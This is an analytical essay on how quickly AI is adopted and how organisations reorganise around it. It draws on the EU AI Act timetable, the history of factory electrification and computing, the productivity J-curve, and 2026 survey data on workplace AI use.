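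So 22 years after the first desert race, self-driving is still in early adoption, and adaptation has hardly begun. Trucking gives an idea of how much remains. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the sociologist Karen Levy's account of what truck drivers do besides driving, such as inspecting the truck, securing the load, making repairs and dealing with customers and paperwork. A haulage company whose trucks drove themselves on the motorway would still need someone to do all this.

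Waymo opened its driverless service to the public sixteen years after the first DARPA race. If a medical use of AI that became conceivable with ChatGPT took equally long, it would reach patients in 2038 and have eight years to spread by 2046. It might well be spreading at its fastest then, because Waymo's recent growth suggests that expansion can be quick once a system is reliable enough. Most uses of AI should take less time, since few of them can kill someone. Even so, an agent that books the wrong flight or refunds the wrong customer costs money, which limits how freely companies can let agents learn from their mistakes.

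### Hospitals and liability

Hospitals have had problems when a model went into use too early. Epic, which makes medical records software, offered a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which made cases easy to spot in the historical data. On the ward, the tool was supposed to warn doctors before they acted, so it would not have that information yet.

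Errors like this are hard to catch in complex models, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this is a major reason why organisations prefer simpler ones. With colleagues, they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting, for example, whether someone will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old, and none used transformers. They take this as evidence that adoption lags decades behind invention. But it could also mean that these uses have settled, and that an authority content with the same simple risk score for twenty years may not adopt anything else.

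In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that diagnoses or treats patients as a medical device, and makers of many such products need its permission before selling them. This requirement delays new tools. It also gives makers a reason to leave approved tools as they are, because a significant change can require a new application. The FDA can now authorise some planned changes in advance, which lets approved software keep improving.

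Uncertainty about liability can slow the adoption of AI. Doctors who rely on bad advice from AI can face malpractice claims, and a company may have to pay for what its chatbot tells customers. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares for bereaved travellers. As long as firms are unsure how much such errors will cost them, they have good reason to keep a person checking the AI's work, or to delay using it. Once courts have decided enough cases, insurers can set prices and firms can copy procedures that have held up in court, which would help to settle how people use AI.

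### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, shows how a law can still change after legislators have passed it. The Act puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples such as software that scores exams, sorts job applications, decides who gets a loan or helps to control a surgical robot. The requirements for many of these uses were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment postponed them until December 2027, coming into force on 27 July, less than a week before the deadline, as the National Law Review explains.

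Most of the dates in the current timetable below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026. The last date comes from Modulos, a company that sells software for complying with such rules.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots |
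| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Rules for older high-risk systems that public authorities use |

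One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. A company that follows these standards can presume that it complies with the Act. Without them, it has to work out for itself what the law requires. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the amendment's changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only given itself more time.

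A delay like this can make change last longer. A hospital that waits for the final rules before buying an AI system might start to reorganise its wards in 2029 instead of 2027, and still be reorganising them well into the 2030s. Another rule in the Act could keep AI systems as they are. Modulos notes that high-risk systems already on the market when the new requirements begin are exempt until their makers significantly change the design. Public authorities lose this exemption in 2030, but a private employer could keep using the same program for sorting job applications indefinitely. The maker would have a reason not to improve it much, because a big improvement would end the exemption.

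The amendment would not by itself count as change in the test for 2046, because it alters the Act without replacing it. European AI law could therefore pass the test even if legislators kept moving deadlines every few years. But all the high-risk rules are due to apply to new systems only seven years after the Commission's first proposal in 2021. If a new kind of AI made the Act obsolete in the late 2030s, writing and introducing a successor could easily run past 2041.

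### Adoption without permission

Critics such as the AI Futures Project think this emphasis on cautious institutions is misplaced. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to buy an AI system, but a doctor can ask a chatbot about a patient this afternoon. Lawyers, students and office workers can also try new tools without approval, and may not tell anyone. On this view, the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted, because their competitors have to follow and institutions eventually accept what their staff already do.

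Narayanan and Kapoor reply that access to AI does not amount to diffusion, and that much of doctors' use is mundane, such as transcribing dictated notes. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024. They also give little weight to the statistic that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, because those users were curious people trying an app that everyone was talking about. A year later the total had apparently grown only to 200 million.

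That slowdown did not last. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so the early figures were a poor guide to how many people would eventually use ChatGPT. These figures give little information about how deeply people use it, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's main concern.

Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why adoption can feel faster than it is. People had years to get used to the internet while computers became cheaper and more websites appeared. New AI features reach everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them, and they usually decide not to.

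The critics' case is strongest where one person's use of AI forces others to respond. In a May 2026 essay in *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can do harm with AI without waiting for any organisation to adopt it. Even a cautious bank has to change its defences quickly when it faces AI-assisted fraud. Students who use AI for homework similarly force schools to change how they set and mark work, even if the schools never buy an AI product. Informal use can therefore disrupt institutions long before they adopt AI themselves. But it does not complete their adaptation, because no individual can rewrite an institution's procedures or legal duties alone.

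### What would count against the thesis

Narayanan and Kapoor make their thesis hard to test with news about AI models. They say a disappointing new model should not make anyone more sympathetic to their view, and a breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of it. They decline to describe 2035 or 2045 because they think human choices could lead to very different futures. They also call their central claim almost tautological. Better evidence against them would come from the later stages, for example if hospitals handed diagnosis over to a new kind of model within two or three years of its release, or if whole industries reorganised around AI that quickly.

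Software development is an early test, because programmers adopted AI quickly and can often undo its mistakes. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan wrote that AI now produces nearly all the code at many companies. They still need software engineers, they release new versions only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much their customers have gained. This fits the thesis so far. But many of these companies reached that level within the past year, and reorganising could take them longer.

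One of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions is easier to check. In 2025 they wrote that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. AI systems have since taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, according to "Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future" (AFP, October 2026). In a separate comparison on questions from summer 2026, a team of AI systems finished in a statistical tie with a team of professional forecasters, who had been far ahead in spring 2025 (Ben Wilson, "FutureEval Summer 2026 Results", December 2026). A tie does not refute the prediction, but the prediction now looks much less likely to hold. If it fails, that will mainly weaken their claim that AI cannot far exceed people in most kinds of thinking, because their argument about slow adoption rests on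 other evidence.

Some critics accept the argument about adoption, at least for the near future. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks the pair are probably closer to right than wrong in doubting that the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But the twenty-year period runs for another eleven years after that, to 2046, and change that starts gradually may not stay gradual.

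In a footnote to their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In a note, Narayanan distinguishes this from automating every task that someone can clearly describe. If only those tasks were automated, people would still do the essential but hard-to-specify work of connecting them, and would still limit the pace. AI that improved itself entirely without people could end that role, and human control with it, and Narayanan suggests that regulators should concentrate on this possibility. Narayanan still expects the main bottlenecks to remain outside the laboratory. However good the models became at designing drugs, for example, someone would still have to test those drugs on patients.

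## Rebuilding organisations around a new technology

American factories began using electric motors in about 1883, but their productivity didn't rise much until the 1920s. In the forty years between, manufacturers had to work out how to design a factory around electric motors. Economists call this complementary investment, meaning spending on the training, new procedures, data and reorganisation that a technology needs before it raises productivity. General-purpose technologies need a lot of it because they aren't designed for any one trade. A bakery and a bank can buy the same computer, but each has to find its own uses for it and then change who does what.

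The economist Paul David made electrification the standard example in a short 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. In 1987 another economist, Robert Solow, had remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". David replied in *Computer and Dynamo*, a longer version of the paper, that dynamos (electric generators) had also once been everywhere but in the economic statistics. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* repeats some of David's figures for the turn of the twentieth century. Twenty years after the light bulb was invented, only 3 percent of American homes used electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery.

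### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

Before electricity, a single steam engine or water wheel usually powered a factory. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the engine or wheel turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried power from the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts even if the work called for a different order. The shafts turned all day even if most machines were idle, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory.

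At first, many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor, as the New England textile mills mentioned earlier did. At one of these mills, in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. Although this did not change how anyone worked, it made sense at the time because the mill could use cheap power from a dam upriver and the owners already knew how to maintain shafts and belts.

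In the 1890s some manufacturers went further and gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting in perhaps 40 workshops. A workshop could stop its motor when its machines weren't needed. Factories typically used 20 to 25 percent less coal this way, but that saved little money, since energy was only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of a product.

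The last step was to put a motor on every machine and take down the shafts. This usually cost more to install, because the separate motors needed five to seven times the total capacity of one motor shared by a group of machines. But manufacturers could now arrange the machines in the order that materials passed through them. Cranes could travel where the shafts had been, skylights could let in more light, and a department could expand without stopping production. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent, or even more, with the same floor space, machinery and workers. His figures came from manufacturers' own estimates, and satisfied manufacturers were probably more willing to report. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had needed several times as much power as the shafts.

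### Forty years to a productivity boom

The table uses data from Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power | Steam engines' share | Growth in output per hour over the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 78% | 27% |
| 1899 | 5% | 81% | 15% |
| 1909 | 25% | 65% | 14% |
| 1919 | 53% | 39% | 12% |
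| 1929 | 78% | 16% | 72% |

Productivity growth slowed in each decade up to 1919, while electricity went from almost nothing to more than half of factory power. Growth then rose sharply. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, find the same break in total factor productivity, which compares output with labour and capital together. In manufacturing, it grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, so a few fast-growing industries cannot explain the boom.

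David and Wright think manufacturers waited mainly because it rarely paid to replace a working factory full of shafts with one designed around motors. Other businesses also had to change first. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their range to run on individual motors, and a 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the machine as a trend. Electricity became cheap and widely available only as the utilities grew. Factories bought the electricity for 36 percent of their motor capacity in 1909 and 57 percent in 1919. Many manufacturers also needed advice. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend them motors and install these at no charge, much as OpenAI has sent its engineers to work with John Deere.

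Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's theory of general-purpose technologies explains how such delays can reinforce one another. An improvement in the basic technology makes it more rewarding to invent things that use it, and those inventions then enlarge the market for the basic technology. Better motors gave toolmakers a reason to redesign their lathes, which in turn gave factories a reason to buy more motors. But each side may wait for the other to move first, so the process starts slowly and can then speed up in many industries at once.

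David and Wright attribute the boom of the 1920s to the combination of electric motors and higher wages. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 the hourly wage of industrial workers, relative to other prices, was 50 to 70 percent higher than ten years before. Employers therefore had a strong reason to save labour just as motors made it easier to do so.

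Jovanovic and Rousseau date the end of the electricity era to about 1929, right after the rapid rebuilding of the 1920s. If AI followed the same course, the organisation of work might change fastest shortly before it settled. Even if offices were in upheaval in 2040, forecasters could not assume that the upheaval would last.

### Disputes about the electric factory

Other historians have questioned how slow the rebuilding was. Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, studied industries in large American urban counties between 1890 and 1940. Early power lines could not carry electricity far at a reasonable cost, so factories near a hydroelectric plant got cheap power long before others did. The study tested whether the productivity gap between industries that used a lot of energy and those that used little grew faster within 70 kilometres of a plant than elsewhere.

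Being close to hydropower had a visible effect on productivity by 1900. By 1920, it had raised productivity in an energy-intensive industry by about 10 percent more than in an industry that needed little energy. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, energy-intensive industries were also using more capital per worker and a different mix of skills and occupations. When Fiszbein and colleagues ignored location and compared only industries, they found the familiar long delay in productivity gains. They conclude that factories could adapt quickly once electricity was worth having, which in most of the country was not until later.

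A firm almost anywhere can buy access to the best AI models today. If lack of cheap power caused most of the forty-year delay, rebuilding around AI should take much less time. But the study does not show that factories near the dams had finished rebuilding by 1900, and some of their early gains may have come from cheaper energy rather than from rebuilding.

*Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) follows individual factories, which is rare because the census records for this period no longer exist. It uses North Carolina state reports on 714 cotton mills. The share of mills using electricity rose from 5 percent in 1905 to 83 percent in 1926. Mills that electrified became more productive than mills that did not, which supports David's view that the gains were real. But the obstacles Damron found had as much to do with money and location as with learning. Corporations electrified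 more readily than partnerships and sole owners, probably because they could raise capital more easily. Mills within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant also electrified more readily. Steam-powered mills switched more often than water-powered ones, whose owners had already invested in their sites.

Ristuccia and Solomou (2014) raise a different challenge in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* They compared the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan and found no general boost to productivity from electric power. The American boom of the 1920s may therefore have depended on conditions that other countries lacked, such as the sudden rise in wages.

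This work suggests that rebuilding around electricity took about ten to twenty years where power was cheap and money was available, and thirty to forty across the United States as a whole. If AI stopped changing and firms everywhere had the same advantages as those near the dams, most could finish rebuilding around it well before 2046.

### Telephone exchanges at AT&T

Replacing even one well-defined job can take much longer than that. In 1891, Almon Strowger patented a telephone exchange that connected calls without an operator. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, began installing automatic exchanges only in 1919 and closed its last manual exchange in 1978.

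James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross argue in *Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns to Automation* (2021) that AT&T was slow to automate its telephone exchanges because it had built nearly every part of its business around the switchboard. To use an automatic exchange, customers needed dial telephones and had to know how to use them, and the company had to adapt its numbering, wiring and billing. At first, automatic exchanges paid off only in large cities. They reached smaller places as the equipment became cheaper and the number of telephones grew.

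In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross report that AT&T automated more than half of its telephone network between 1920 and 1940. Operators who were working when automation came were more likely to be in a lower-paid occupation or out of work ten years later, although younger women found other jobs.

AT&T's case also shows how a single slow change can keep the organisation of work unsettled. A slow transition can pass the test for 2046 if each firm reorganises only once. But AT&T converted one exchange after another for almost sixty years, so it would have counted as reorganising in most of those years. A bank that brings AI into one department at a time could also count as reorganising year after year, even if it used the same AI throughout.

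### How computing kept starting again

Computing had no finishing point like the one electrification reached when every machine had its own motor. The first business computers, the mainframes of the 1950s, were large and needed specially built rooms and their own technical staff. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, describes how many offices in the 1970s then bought machines that did only word processing, for documents such as contracts and insurance forms. Personal computers replaced these in the mid-1980s because people could use them for many things and upgrade them with new software.

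Personal computers changed surprisingly little about how firms worked. They made documents look better and let people produce more of them, but firms mostly kept the same structure. Many employees even used their computers as substitutes for cheaper mainframe terminals. David compares this stage to group drive in factories, when owners added electric motors but kept some of the shafts.

Constant improvement was part of the problem. Software makers kept adding features, and in 1995 Nathan Myhrvold of Microsoft joked that software was a gas that expands to fill its container. Less skilled users had more to learn with each new version. In David's words, "the disruptive effects of relentless innovation are inimical to the stabilization of routine". By contrast, a factory owner who had put a motor on every machine could later buy a better motor without moving the machine.

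In the 1990s, computer networks and the internet forced firms to reconsider their structure, because they had to decide who owned shared data and who looked after it. David expected the next big change to come from hand-held devices that helped people with specific tasks on the move. Apple released the iPhone in 2007, and smartphones later changed work such as taxi driving, deliveries and repairs. By then, businesses had been using computers for more than half a century and were still reorganising work around them.

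Some economists thought the comparison with electricity was unfair because computers became cheaper so much faster. David replied that the difference was smaller than it looked. By one estimate, the real price of computer services fell by 7.9 percent a year between 1987 and 1993, while that of electric power fell by 7.0 percent a year between 1899 and 1948. Jack Triplett, one of the critics, thought the figure for computers was too low. But David's main answer was that price alone doesn't determine the pace of change, which depends on how hard it is to change everything else. The same would apply to AI, which keeps getting cheaper while retraining staff does not.

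### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can at first make a technology look less useful than it is, and later more useful. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain how in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). When a bank pays fifty employees to redesign how it approves loans, the national accounts record their wages but not the new procedure, even though it may be worth as much as a new building. Economists call such assets intangible capital.

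The standard way to measure productivity growth is to take the growth of output and subtract the part that more capital and labour can explain:

g_A = g_Y − αg_K − (1 − α)g_L

Here g_Y, g_K and g_L are the growth rates of output, capital and labour, and α is capital's share of income. The remainder, g_A, is the growth of total factor productivity. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson add the intangible capital that the accounts leave out. In simplified form, their correction is:

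true growth ≈ g_A + i·g_I − u·g_U

Investment in intangible capital equals a share i of measured output and grows at the rate g_I. The firm produced this capital, so the growth of the investment has to be added. The existing stock of intangible capital earns a share u of output and grows at the rate g_U. The growth of the stock has to be subtracted, because the stock helps to produce the output just as machines do.

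Suppose true productivity grows by 2.5 percent every year. In the early years, firms rapidly increase their spending on reorganisation. Later, this spending stops growing, but firms can profit from a large stock of new procedures and trained staff.

| | Early years | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Measured productivity growth | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Add the growth of intangible investment (i × g_I) | 5% × 40% = 2.0% | 5% × 0% = 0% |
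| Subtract the growth of the intangible stock (u × g_U) | 2% × 25% = 0.5% | 10% × 5% = 0.5% |
| True productivity growth | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The official figures would understate growth by 1.5 percentage points a year at first and overstate it by half a point later. Measured productivity dips below its true path and then climbs, tracing roughly a J shape. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate that counting the intangibles associated with computer hardware and software would have put American productivity 15.9 percent above the official level at the end of 2017.

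If this is right, a surge in measured productivity would suggest that firms had done most of their rebuilding and were now benefiting from it. Weak figures are harder to interpret, because they could reflect either investments that will raise productivity later or investments that were wasted. David warned in 2000 that firms in such a transition also spend money on approaches that turn out not to work.

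The best evidence of a J-curve for AI comes from manufacturing. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), Kristina McElheran and colleagues used US Census Bureau data to follow manufacturers that adopted AI. Productivity fell at first, especially in older firms, which had also cut back on some of their established management practices. Firms that had adopted early did better later. The study covers the years before ChatGPT, when factories usually used AI systems for tasks such as inspecting products or predicting machine failures. Installing such systems takes more work than opening a chatbot, so the initial losses from chatbots may well be smaller.

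### ChatGPT inside organisations

For today's AI, the most detailed evidence comes from OpenAI's records. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied organisations that had bought ChatGPT Enterprise, the version companies manage for their staff, between January 2024 and March 2026. All five researchers work for OpenAI or were its paid contractors. To see who used the product, they looked at 1,764 organisations, with more than 17 million messages, six months after each had bought it. Automated systems sorted the messages by task for a smaller group of 973 organisations.

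The amount of text that ChatGPT Enterprise produced rose about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among firms that already had the product in June 2025, it rose almost fourfold, so about half of the growth came from existing customers.

People throughout the organisation used it. At the average firm, managers and directors made up about 24 percent of weekly users, engineers and other technical staff about 11 percent, and finance and marketing about 5 percent each. These groups overlap because the first figure is based on seniority and the others on type of job. Employees at the start of their careers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user in their firm. In a given week, more than half of users asked for help with documentation or technical writing, and nearly half with technical digital work. Accountants used it more for tax and finance, and salespeople for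 selling.

People in those jobs did most of these things before, so in that respect the firms resemble the mill in Taftville, which ran its old looms on a new motor. But the records contain messages and job titles, and a firm that had reorganised its jobs might produce similar records. Nearly all of this use also came from ordinary ChatGPT, with little from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Chatterji and colleagues mention another study, from 2025, in which heavy users of AI took on a wider range of tasks and spent more of their time supervising and checking the AI's work. These changes are closer to what David meant by reorganisation.

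The American listed companies that bought ChatGPT Enterprise were much larger than those that did not, with a median of 2,934 employees against 424. They had also spent more per employee on administration, sales and other overheads in the years up to 2021. Economists often use such spending as a rough measure of investment in organisation, so this fits the idea that AI is more useful to firms that already have the right procedures and staff. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because the link was only half as strong, and no longer statistically significant, outside technology and other industries that do a lot of research. And companies without ChatGPT Enterprise may have been using a competitor's AI.

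### Electricity or computing?

In the OpenAI data, use accelerated in early 2026 among all customers at about the same time, whether they had bought the product that year or two years before. If firms had mainly been working through their own reorganisation, each would have sped up a similar length of time after it started using the product. The shared timing suggests that something affected them all, perhaps a better model. This is some evidence that AI is more like computing than electricity, because firms that had spent two years getting used to ChatGPT were then adjusting to something new, as computer users did when the internet arrived.

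AI has also changed form quickly. A chatbot helps people with their existing jobs, so a firm can adopt it without changing much. A firm that uses an agent to handle customers' complaints from start to finish has to decide who checks the agent's work and what the complaints department is for. Companies that had only just trained their staff to write good prompts now have to make these decisions.

The main parts of a universal electricity supply were in place by about 1903, according to David. Manufacturers then had more than twenty years to rebuild around a technology that improved but did not fundamentally change. Firms have had no such period of stability with AI so far, and in this respect AI is closer to computing.

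AI could still become more like electricity. If firms settle on an arrangement in which people decide what needs doing, agents do it, and people check the results, better models might fit into it as better motors fitted the same machines. The outcome depends on whether new models mostly do the same job better or take over parts of other people's jobs. At the moment they often take over parts of other people's jobs, since employers can hand over more kinds of work as models become able to do them.

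Personal computers, the internet and smartphones reached businesses roughly 12 to 15 years apart. If a new form of AI arrived every 15 years and firms needed ten years to rebuild around it, they would be rebuilding two thirds of the time. The breaks between rebuilds would last five years, barely as long as the test period of 2041 to 2046. If new forms arrived every ten years or less, there would be no breaks.

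All such historical comparisons are shaky. *Are We Living in the Middle of an Industrial Revolution? (1997)* warns that they are especially dangerous for technology, where change is unpredictable, cumulative and irreversible. David also insisted that the dynamo's history could not be used to predict how fast or in what form computers would spread, because that depended on decisions people had yet to make.

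### Computers already on the desk

Electrifying a factory meant new motors, new wiring and often a new building, whereas AI runs on computers and phones that people already have. This is a good reason to expect faster adoption, because it removes the main obstacle David and Wright identified, which was that old factories were still too good to scrap. It also removes much of the need for capital, which held back small owners in North Carolina.

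But the history of computing suggests that equipment was only one cause of delay. Offices had plenty of personal computers by 1990, and Solow's complaint was that they seemed to make so little difference. Much of what was too good to scrap was software, and firms kept running and extending old mainframe programs for decades without rewriting them for faster machines. An insurer today may have a thirty-year-old claims system that works well enough, with procedures, contracts and job descriptions that depend on it. Buying an AI subscription replaces none of these. AI might help to rewrite the old programs, but managers would still have to agree on what the new ones should do.

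### Firms that start from scratch

A new firm has no old layout to work around. Devine found that electric utilities had more success with companies putting up new buildings than with those that already generated their own power. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company opened a factory in Connecticut with workshops in six wings, a plan that would have been very awkward with shafts and belts. Many of the mills in Damron's data were also new, because the cotton industry was moving to the South. This may help explain why electricity spread through the mills in only about twenty years. Something similar may be happening with AI. Chatterji and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kim and Koning, who found that start-ups built around AI were smaller than comparable firms, with fewer layers of management and a larger share of engineers.

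How much difference this makes depends on how fast new firms take over from old ones. If new firms took over 2 percent of the older firms' remaining work each year, they would have about a third of the industry's work after twenty years. At 4 percent, they would have a little more than half. Competition might push the older firms to change sooner. But in an industry where a newcomer needs a licence or a hospital building, even 2 percent may be too high.

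The way new firms organise work also becomes outdated. A firm that opened in 2023 might have planned its jobs around people who type questions into a chatbot and edit the answers. If its competitors now leave the whole task to agents, it has to reorganise too, three years after it started.

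## How widely and how deeply AI is used in late 2026

By spring 2026, 45 percent of employed Americans used generative AI for their jobs, but it assisted only about one working hour in sixteen. The first figure measures breadth and the second depth. Breadth seems to be near the middle of its S-curve and depth still near the bottom, so the two could level off at very different times.

### Four technologies on one clock

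Esposito and Zhang compare generative AI, which they date from GPT-2, with three earlier technologies at a similar age. They date electricity from 1896, when a line began carrying power from Niagara Falls to Buffalo.

| Technology | First usable product | Use at work | Years since first product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1896 | 10% of factory power | 8 |
| Personal computer | 1977 | 25% of workers | 7 |
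| Internet | 1995 | 42% of workers | 6 |
| Generative AI | 2019 | 45% of workers | 7 |

AI took seven years to reach a level of use at work that computers took 16 years to reach. The pattern at home is similar. Five to six years after GPT-2, 39 to 45 percent of adults used generative AI. Internet access reached that share of households after five years, PCs after 22 and electricity after 26.

Firms have adopted AI more slowly than their employees, as they did with electricity and the PC. In October 2026, 24 percent of American employers used AI.

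### Two surveys and a changed question

For *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, Bick, Blandin and Deming survey a nationally representative online sample of employed Americans aged 18 to 64 every quarter. The share who answered yes to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" fell from 33.3 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 31.0 percent in the fourth, then rose every quarter to 45.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

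Other surveys differ. Gallup found that 50 percent of 23,717 employees used AI at work in February 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce*. But use at work recently fell in a survey by Hartley and colleagues, which is included in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's comparison of surveys, *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* Most of the evidence suggests that use is rising, but the exact level is uncertain.

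The figure for firms comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which changed its question in November 2025. Until then it asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", which left out uses such as writing advertisements or doing the accounts. The new question covers "any business function". The share of firms answering yes rose from 10 percent in September to 17.3 percent in November, according to EIG, an American think tank. Most of that jump must come from the wording, since the share had taken more than a year and a half to climb from 4.6 to 10 percent on the old question. Only the rise from 17 to 24 percent over the following eleven months reflects new users.

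A count of firms also gives a hairdresser with two employees the same weight as a national bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18 percent of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees. According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 37 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI. Between December 2025 and May 2026, use grew among firms with 20 or more employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones.

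Another estimate weighted by employment is 78 percent. TechInformed attributes the gap between 18 and 78 percent to large employers adopting AI earlier. But the same kind of weighting raises the Census figure only to 32 percent, so the surveys must also differ in whom they ask or what they count as use.

### When breadth would level off

These figures allow a rough projection. If adoption follows a logistic curve and everybody eventually adopts AI, then ln(Y / (1 − Y)), where Y is the share who have adopted it, rises by the same amount, b, every year. Two surveys from different dates are then enough to calculate b and the date when Y reaches 90 percent, at which point ln(Y / (1 − Y)) equals 2.197.

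| | Workers | Firms |
|---|---|---|
| First share | 33.3%, third quarter of 2024 | 17%, November 2025 |
| ln(Y / (1 − Y)) | −0.695 | −1.586 |
| Second share | 45.2%, second quarter of 2026 | 24%, October 2026 |
| ln(Y / (1 − Y)) | −0.193 | −1.153 |
| Years between them | 1.75 | 0.92 |
| Rise per year, b | 0.502 / 1.75 = 0.287 | 0.433 / 0.92 = 0.47 |
| Further years to reach 90% | (2.197 + 0.193) / 0.287 = 8.3 | (2.197 + 1.153) / 0.47 = 7.1 |
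| Date | late 2034 | late 2033 |

If both shares follow these curves, their growth would fall below two percentage points a year by about 2036. Breadth of use would then meet the test for settling with five years to spare.

Two points are a very weak basis for a forecast. Starting the workers' curve one quarter later, at the dip to 31.0 percent, brings the date forward to 2032. A forecaster who overlooked the new Census question and drew a curve from 10 percent in October 2025 to 24 percent a year later would expect firms to reach 90 percent by the start of 2030. The old question gives some support to the firms' projection. By that measure, use rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to 10 percent in October 2025, and a curve through those two points reaches 90 percent in 2034.

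The ceiling is a bigger problem, because two data points fit curves with almost any ceiling above them. If only 70 percent of workers will ever use AI, the same data imply that use will reach nine tenths of that ceiling in 2030.

Such a projection can fail, as it would have for office computers. A curve through the shares of workers using computers in 1984 and 1989 predicts 48 percent for 1993, close to the actual 46 percent, but it predicts 74 percent for 2003, when the actual share was 56 percent. Growth in workers' internet use slowed even more abruptly. In Esposito and Zhang's figures, the share using it rose from 16 percent in 1997 to 42 percent in 2001, which would have implied almost 60 percent by 2003, but it was still 42 percent that year.

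If AI followed either example, its spread among workers would slow early, and a forecaster could mistake the pause for the end. But slower growth would still count as settled under the two-point rule. Breadth would fail the test only if AI's spread slowed sharply now and sped up again in the 2040s, perhaps because a new kind of AI had become useful to people such as nurses and drivers.

### Many users, few hours

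The economists behind the workers' tracker also showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation. They asked which tasks the workers performed and, if they used AI, which ones it regularly helped them complete. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes AI adoption as widespread but shallow. In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But fewer than 3 percent of tasks have an adoption rate above 50 percent, and none exceeds 70 percent.

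In some jobs that should suit AI, few workers use it. Based on their tasks, 61 percent of medical secretaries should be using AI, but only 16.8 percent are, probably because they handle sensitive records. In contrast, 49 percent of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use it, about twice as many as predicted. People who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do. If experience is the cause, people will keep using AI for more of their tasks for some time after the last newcomers have started.

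The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports the tracker's figures on hours. The table compares them with the share of workers who had used AI in the past week. The last row divides the second by the first, assuming that users and non-users work equally long weeks.

| | Third quarter of 2024, approximately | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who used AI in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
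| Working hours that AI assisted | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Working hours that AI saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| Share of a weekly user's hours that AI assisted | 14.5% | 16.1% |

AI-assisted hours grew by about half, and roughly three quarters of that growth came from new users. The average user's reliance on AI rose only a little. If every worker used AI as intensively as current users do, it would assist only about 16 percent of hours.

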